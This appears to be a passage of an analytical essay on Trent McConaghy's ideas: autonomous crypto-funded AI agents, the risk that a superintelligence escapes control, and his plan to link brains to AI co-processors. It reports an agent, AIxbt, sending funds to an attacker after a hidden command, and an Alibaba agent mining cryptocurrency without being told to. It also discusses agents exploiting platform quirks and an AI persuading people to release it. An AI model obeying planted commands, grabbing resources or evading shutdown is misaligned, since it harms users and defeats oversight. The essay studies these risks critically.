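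Truth Terminal owned well under 1 percent of that. Its wallet held tokens worth tens of millions of dollars at one point, partly because people sent it their own coins in the hope that it would promote those coins. GOAT later lost more than 90 percent of its value. Truth Terminal showed that a chatbot can attract a surprisingly large amount of money from people who find it funny, but its maker, Ayrey, controlled the wallet, so the chatbot could never keep the money from him.

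ai16z, an investment fund with an AI character as its public face, followed in October 2024. It raised only about $75,000, and by early January 2025 its tokens had a total market value above $2 billion. The fund's own investments were worth a small fraction of that. People led by the programmer Shaw Walters set it up and kept control of its treasury, and within a year the tokens had lost more than 90 percent of their value. Neither project produced anything like an AI billionaire.

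Spore.fun, launched in 2024, is closer to what McConaghy had in mind. Its agents hold their own wallets on sealed chips, issue tokens to pay their running costs and breed successors, though some lines have died out. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such projects depend on one source of income, usually joke tokens, which leaves them exposed if a platform changes its rules.

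*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public blockchain register that gives agents an identity and a reputation, and found that most of the identities never became active agents. On Ethereum, 53 percent of the identities had no link to a description of the agent.

Active agents can lose large sums by mistake. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had secretly given it a command. A bank might have reversed either payment, but the feature of blockchains that keeps people from seizing an agent's wealth also keeps them from reversing its mistakes.

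Other agents spend money that belongs to their users. Marino and Juels describe payment products that let an agent shop for someone through a bank account or an existing payment network. The user can disconnect the account. Such an agent could still waste a lot of money, but it can't build up funds that it would keep after the user disconnects it.

### Agents that could pay their own way

Qu and colleagues recently defined a fully independent, or self-sovereign, agent by four properties. It works without live human supervision, earns enough to pay for its own operation, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapts when conditions change. They think such agents are possible in the near term but acknowledge that no complete example exists.

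According to the April 2026 paper, small errors build up over long jobs, and an agent that changes its own code may break things that used to work. An agent can also finish a job but lose money because of computing costs. Models have improved quickly since the paper appeared, so errors are probably becoming less of a problem. It is less clear that the same is true of running costs, because an agent that is cheaper to run also faces cheaper competitors.

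Qu and colleagues give two reasons why developers might build an agent that nobody controls, in reply to the objection that no sensible developer would. An agent that doesn't rely on a single platform may earn more for its maker, and some people would release one just to see what happened. Bitcoin and the World Wide Web also began as experiments. An agent could also end up without an owner even if nobody chose to release it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* considers agents that might keep earning for nobody after their owners die.

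Another objection is that governments and cloud companies would step in. Qu and colleagues answer that this would affect how common the agents are, but not whether they exist. This is probably true, but the agents could exist without humans losing control. Nobody has managed to eliminate computer viruses, yet people haven't lost control of the world to them. A few small agents that barely earn their server fees would be a similar problem. For humanity to lose control, the agents would have to become rich or very capable.

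### Why generous machines might lose out

The hopeful version of Nature 2.0 depends on machines that give their profits away, and these would have to compete with machines that don't. In an invented example, two agents each start with $1 million and earn 10 percent a year. One gives all its profit to a basic income. After 25 years it has given away $2.5 million and still has $1 million. The other reinvests everything and has about $10.8 million. It now owns 92 percent of their combined wealth, even though nobody programmed either agent to seek power.

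The comparison would stay the same if each agent also had a 10 percent chance every year of losing everything. Only about 7 in 100 agents of either kind would survive for 25 years, and the agents that reinvest would still end up with 10.8 times as much on average. Giving away less would narrow the gap. A generous agent that kept half its profit would grow to about $3.4 million, about a third of what the reinvesting agent would have.

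The basic worry seems right, because if people release many agents and leave them alone, the ones that keep their money will tend to own a growing share of the total. In Spore.fun, where agents pass traits to their successors, researchers have already seen some agents exploit quirks of the platform to get ahead. But the example assumes that both agents can keep earning 10 percent however large they get, which few businesses manage. Customers might also prefer the generous agent, and a government could tax the one that keeps its money.

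An agent could also cause harm without anyone intending it. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximize revenue may discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. They think good training would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out. They suggest that courts should be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds, and that the people who profit from releasing it should stay liable.

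### "Unplug it"

McConaghy doesn't think people could stop a superintelligence by unplugging it. In his slides, *A solarpunk future from today's AI, blockchain, and brain technologies*, he says only that a superintelligence is smart, "So it's already sovereign". He explained why on The Jim Rutt Show. By the time anyone wanted to unplug it, he said, it would have moved onto a decentralized network, and people could no more turn it off than they can turn off Bitcoin. He argued that stronger confinement wouldn't help, because a superintelligence could talk somebody into letting it out. He mentioned Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who got into many systems by phoning people and asking for their passwords.

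The comparison with Bitcoin is weaker than it looks. Bitcoin's record-keeping software can run on a home computer, and thousands of people want to keep it running. A superintelligence would probably need a lot of specialized hardware, whose owners could switch it off. McConaghy could reply that the owners would welcome a paying customer and might not know who it was. That would make it harder for governments to shut the AI down, but big data centers are easier to find than home computers.

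McConaghy also skips a step when he argues that a smart AI would become sovereign. An AI has to escape human control before it can spread, and weaker systems may well try first and fail. Marino and Juels report that researchers at Alibaba found one of their agents mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had told it to do. It is alarming that the agent was acquiring resources unprompted, but the researchers noticed, and a series of such failures would give people time to respond. The danger is that people ignore these warnings, or that an AI becomes able to hide what it's doing before anyone has seen many of them.

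Blockchains matter little to this part of the argument. An AI that could persuade engineers to release it could presumably also persuade people to give it access to ordinary data centers. A blockchain would help it by letting it hold and spend money without a bank account, but banning AI DAOs wouldn't make a superintelligence safe.

### Humans as ants

If a superintelligence did escape, McConaghy thinks it might treat people the way people treat ants. He told Rutt that humans are more than a thousand times smarter than ants and don't respect their rights. If ants asked humans to make themselves only as smart as ants, humans would tell them to go away. A superintelligence might be as far above humans as humans are above ants. McConaghy didn't claim to know the odds that it would respect human rights, which he said might be 10 percent or 90 percent.

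The comparison to ants leaves out important differences. Ants didn't create humans, whereas people choose what to train an AI on and can test it before they release it. Ants also can't bargain with humans, and Peter Salib's argument that AIs with property rights would have something to lose by attacking people depends on humans and AIs being able to bargain.

But training and testing are imperfect, and such a bargain weakens as the AI gets stronger. An AI could also harm people without hating them, just as builders pour concrete over an anthill without hating ants. McConaghy's argument requires only that nothing guarantees a superintelligence will treat people well. To refute it, someone would have to show that people can reliably give a superintelligence the aims they intend, and nobody has done that so far.

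## Joining human brains to computers as a response

McConaghy wants to connect each person's brain to a computer that works alongside it, then improve both the computer and the connection until people can compete with superintelligence. He described the idea in a 2024 essay, "bci/acc: A Pragmatic Path to Compete with Artificial Superintelligence". The "acc" comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to develop faster. He defended the essay soon afterwards on The Jim Rutt Show.

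In his slides, McConaghy arrives at this answer mainly by rejecting others:

| Reaction to superintelligence | His objection |
|---|---|
| Unplug it if it causes problems | It will already have spread to computers that nobody can switch off |
| Slow down, then solve the problem | There are "no actual brakes" |
| Get an AI to solve it | A clown emoji |
| Let everyone build it, and speed up | AI would still overtake people |
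| Let go, because this is evolution | Humanity wants a role in the future |

McConaghy favors finding a "competitive substrate", meaning hardware for human minds that can keep up with the chips AI runs on. Brain-computer interfaces would provide one, and he considers them mostly an engineering problem by now. Uploading, or copying a whole mind into a computer, would also provide one, but he thinks it is too far off to help.

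Choosing by elimination works only if the objections to the other options are good, and McConaghy's vary in quality. He is right that speeding up wouldn't protect people by itself. He told Rutt that millions of AIs might keep one another in check, as the branches of the American government do, but they could do that and still ignore humans. His only response to the idea of getting an AI to solve the problem is an emoji. The idea deserves a fuller answer, because it is now part of the most detailed plan for slowing down.

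### The case for slowing down

McConaghy thinks a slowdown in AI development would fail because everyone would have to join it, and a single country or company that kept going could dominate the rest. He also expects governments to use safety as an excuse for surveillance.

The best reply is that a defector would struggle to hide. Training the most capable AI takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computing used in training and check compliance by tracking the chips.

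The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more detailed proposal called Plan A in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write it, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers the size of small cities, and inspectors could trace many of the others through sales records. If these estimates are roughly right, a country that secretly used the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.

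Under Plan A, companies would stop in the mid-2030s at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. They would keep these AIs in guarded data centers and have them work on making superintelligence safe. This is fairly close to McConaghy's thinking. In his slides, he asks whether people can align something a thousand times smarter than they are, and answers "Start with 1x."

The politics are the weak point. The blog post notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says Plan A's authors give it or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it happens.

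McConaghy may therefore be right that rivals won't agree to slow down, but he presents this political prediction as if a slowdown were impossible. A slowdown would also help his project, since brain implants take years to test. But he hopes people will train AI on computers with many different owners, which would make the inspectors' job much harder.

### A computer that grows with the link

McConaghy says he thinks much faster than he can talk. A powerful computer that received instructions only at the speed of speech would do most of its work unsupervised, and its aims might drift from its owner's. He would therefore start with a weak computer, which he calls a co-processor, and add power only as the connection improved. He compares this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots in which people rate answers and the model learns to give more of the kind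 they rate highly. In his version, one person's brain would constantly correct its own co-processor.

The co-processor would start with about 10 percent of the brain's processing power and grow in stages to 1,000 times the brain's power. McConaghy expects it to feel like part of the body, as a bicycle does to a practiced rider. He thinks the brain could control it until it was between one and five times as powerful as the brain. Past that point, he told Rutt, a new intelligence might emerge on the silicon side. It might feel like part of the person, or more like a child who takes advice but makes its own decisions.

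Growing from 10 percent of the brain's power to 1,000 times its power is a 10,000-fold increase. According to the slides, implants should increase bandwidth, the amount of information the link carries per second, by 100 times or more. With a 100-fold increase, each bit of feedback would have to guide 100 times as much computing as at the start. Bandwidth would need to increase 10,000-fold to keep supervision as close as it was at first.

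McConaghy relies on consumer demand to push the technology forward, and his plan doesn't make people wait until their brain-computer link can supervise a co-processor before they buy one. Consumers who want to think faster or make more money will want the most powerful co-processor they can buy, even if their link can't supervise it.

### Ten bits per second

A faster link helps only if the brain has more to send through it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second. One of their examples is an expert typist who types 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each keystroke carries only about one bit. Meister told The Transmitter that such a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.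 Picking one of them takes about ten yes-or-no choices, or 10 bits.

At that rate, someone who spent 16 waking hours only supervising a co-processor could give it 576,000 bits of deliberate feedback, or 72 kilobytes, about the size of a 12,000-word plain text file. The co-processor might be doing a thousand brains' worth of work.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) applies the estimate to implants. It points out that the 10 bits include only information that changes the outcome of a task, so pressing a key harder adds nothing. More electrodes could make typing by thought more reliable without helping the person decide more quickly what to type. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

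Other scientists think the figure leaves out a lot. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), called it "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that unconscious processes such as walking could involve much higher rates. For example, Paradromics, which makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, using 14 groups of joints, 10 possible positions for each and 10 updates a second. But even Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in promoting high bandwidth, says the limits on the mind seem to undermine the idea of transcendence through brain-computer interfaces.

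McConaghy could reply that a co-processor might learn from signals people don't send deliberately, such as the brain's automatic response to a mistake. He also points out that brains adapt, as when telegraph operators learned to hear Morse code almost as speech. Unconscious signals might well carry more than 10 bits per second, and they would be useful for steering a robot arm. But judging whether a complicated plan is wise takes conscious thought, and a very powerful co-processor would need that kind of supervision most.

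### Continuing in silicon

In McConaghy's last stage, a 90-year-old is on their deathbed with a failing brain and a co-processor 1,000 times as powerful. The person disconnects the brain, which McConaghy compares to clipping a fingernail, and continues in silicon.

This is a claim about personal identity, and the ratio of computing power doesn't support it. A company's servers do far more arithmetic than its accountant's brain, but if the accountant died, they wouldn't live on in the servers. For a person to continue in silicon, it would have to contain their memories, character and concerns, and perhaps their consciousness. A co-processor that mostly looked things up and planned the day could become enormously powerful without containing any of these.

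The best evidence for McConaghy's view is that some children with severe epilepsy have had half of their brain removed or disconnected and have grown up as recognizably the same people. A person can therefore survive the loss of a lot of brain tissue. But the remaining half was already doing the same kind of work, and doctors know from experience that it can take over. *Research direction*, a speculative proposal on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to providing such a substitute in silicon, because it involves training an artificial neural network to predict the activity of a person's neurons. McConaghy's co-processor adds new abilities to the brain and doesn't need to learn to replace it.

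His scenario also makes the step look easier by having the brain die at the right moment. If the same person cut the link at 50, in good health, there would be both a person with a working brain and a computer that claimed to be that person. The person would presumably still be afraid of dying, even with the computer running. If the computer is a separate individual in that case, it's hard to see why it would become the original person just because the brain stopped working.

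The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that strict identity isn't what matters in survival, and that people should care whether their memories and character continue in the right way. On that view, a co-processor that had absorbed a person's memories and character might be nearly as good as survival. But people would have trouble finding out whether it had. McConaghy says the silicon side would insist that it was the person whether or not this was true, so they couldn't find out by asking it. If it were more like the person's child, the person would have died and the co-processor would be their successor.

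### Headsets or implants first

McConaghy describes two ways to bring high-bandwidth brain-computer links to millions of people. Elon Musk's company Neuralink is starting with implants. It is developing the hardware and seeking approval to treat patients, and will later have to persuade healthy people to get implants. The other way starts with a headset that requires no surgery, because regulators approve such devices more easily. If enough people liked it, they would ask for better performance, and some would eventually accept surgery or optogenetics, which alters the genes of neurons so that they respond to light.

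McConaghy complains in his slides that regulators focus mostly on narrow medical safety and give little attention to the danger superintelligence poses to everyone. He predicts that either Western governments will allow enhancement because of that danger, or "hungry smaller nations will do it first."

McConaghy's ideas for early products include:

- silent messaging, in which people write with eye movements, brain signals or barely perceptible speech and read the replies on their glasses;
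- recorded memory, in which glasses film what the wearer sees and the wearer searches the recordings by thinking;
- conversation in pictures, in which brain signals prompt an AI to draw what someone imagines and a friend replies with another image.

Rutt was skeptical. He had bought Google Glass, found no use for it and eventually given it away for a museum. He doubted people would wear a headset to send slow text messages, and thought a product would need to be about five times better than what they already had. McConaghy agreed and hoped dozens of companies would try different ideas.

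Brain signals are also harder to read from outside the skull than he suggested. He told Rutt that Stephen Hawking had typed his books using EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, but Hawking used a hand switch and later a sensor that detected cheek movements. In 2025 researchers at Meta recorded the brain activity of 35 volunteers as they typed and tried to work out the letters from it. With EEG, the researchers got 67 percent of the characters wrong. A magnetic scanner reduced this to 32 percent, but it weighs about half a ton and needs a shielded room.

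McConaghy suggests using near-infrared light for pictures, since it can measure changes in blood flow near the surface of the brain. Blood flow takes several seconds to respond fully to brain activity. That might be fast enough for choosing a photograph, but it's too slow for the rapid exchange of images that he and Rutt hoped would develop into a new language.

### What implants can do

Implants have made much more progress, almost entirely as medical devices. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), published by MIT, predicts that interfaces between brains and AI will be among the most transformative uses of AI within ten years. Its examples are restoring speech, giving paralyzed people control of their surroundings and treating disorders that don't respond to medicine.

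The speech results are impressive. A team at the University of California, Davis, gave a 256-electrode brain implant to a man with ALS, a disease that destroys muscle control. By 2025 he had used it at home for thousands of hours, communicating at about 56 words a minute. That year another Californian team reported that a woman who had lost her speech to a stroke could produce 47.5 words a minute in a synthetic voice, from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Ordinary conversation is about 150 words a minute.

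Neuralink, which has more patients, implanted its first device in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later. In a 2024 test of moving a cursor to targets, its first patient reached 8 bits per second, while the company's engineers reached about 10 with a mouse. The implant was a great help to someone who couldn't move his hands, but it would not have made the engineers any faster. Sending information into the brain is less advanced. Implants have so far produced simple sensations, such as a touch on the hand or spots of light.

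### Keys to one's own thoughts

McConaghy told The Jim Rutt Show that privacy is almost certainly the biggest obstacle to mass adoption of implants. He wants to protect "cognitive liberty", meaning that people's thoughts remain their own. A device that records brain activity could expose it to governments, criminals, technology companies or a jealous partner.

This became less hypothetical in August 2025, when Stanford researchers decoded sentences that four people with implants only imagined saying. The system got up to 74 percent of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. It also sometimes picked up inner speech that participants hadn't been asked to produce, such as silent counting. The researchers tested a safeguard that kept decoding off until the person thought of a password, which the system recognized more than 98 percent of the time.

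McConaghy's solution is to give people the private keys to their own brain data, an idea borrowed from Bitcoin. His slides sum it up as "Not your keys, not your thoughts". This could stop a company from reading stored recordings without permission. But a messaging app would still have to decode brain signals to send a message, so users would have to trust the app with their thoughts, and a leak could not be undone. An employer could also make access a condition of the job.

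McConaghy admits no full solution exists. Keys would work better alongside laws on what companies may do with the data once they can read it. Chile added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021, and in 2023 its supreme court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data.

### Opening the brain to a hostile AI

Rutt raised the more frightening possibility that a hostile AI, which can now influence people only with words and images, could use the link to act on their neurons directly. McConaghy answered that the co-processor would stay aligned with its owner because its connection to the owner's brain would be much faster than its connection to the outside world. He said that if it really was part of the person, it made no sense to talk about it hacking them, but he conceded that it might only be pretending to be part of the person.

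A slow connection to the outside world gives little protection, because an attack can be as small as the single hidden command that fooled the agent AIxbt. A co-processor could avoid the worst of the danger by reading brain signals and replying only on a screen, as McConaghy's early products would. The danger becomes serious once information flows quickly in both directions, as he eventually wants.

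A commenter on the forum post *We have to Upgrade* argued that nobody should let an AI they don't trust read from and write to human brains, and that an AI trying to help would understand ordinary speech very well. McConaghy would say that his co-processor earns trust by starting out weak. That is less convincing because a machine that behaves well when it is weak can't be relied on to do so when it is a thousand times stronger.

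### Whether people could keep up

Even a perfectly loyal co-processor might lose to AIs that don't have to wait for a brain. McConaghy accepts this possibility but hopes that humans, who start with nearly all of the world's money and hardware, can give their own co-processors a head start. Rutt offered chess as an encouraging example, saying that teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone for about 18 years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. McConaghy had seen something similar in chip design, where engineers knew about practical problems that the software didn't account for. But chess programs eventually got so good that human help stopped mattering, and Rutt thought a similar advantage for humans working with AI might last only 1.8 years.

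*BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, an essay on the same forum, doubts that humans can compete with populations of AIs that copy and modify themselves, because people use more energy and take decades to raise a new generation. In the discussion below AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, someone who worked on the scenario also worried that people with brain implants might use their new abilities to build superintelligence sooner.

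McConaghy estimated in early 2024 that superintelligence was three to ten years away, between 2027 and 2034. The early end of that range now looks realistic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

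Neither milestone is quite the superintelligence McConaghy has in mind, which would be far beyond any expert. But AI that can do AI research could make superintelligence arrive much sooner. In one simple model that Lifland and colleagues cite, superintelligence is about a year away if AI can keep improving itself through better software alone.

McConaghy wants at least millions of people to have high-bandwidth links by then. Neuralink went from one patient to 21 in two years. If its patient count kept growing 21-fold every two years, which would be extremely fast for brain surgery, it would reach a million people around 2033. The implants would also have to transmit data much faster than a computer mouse does.
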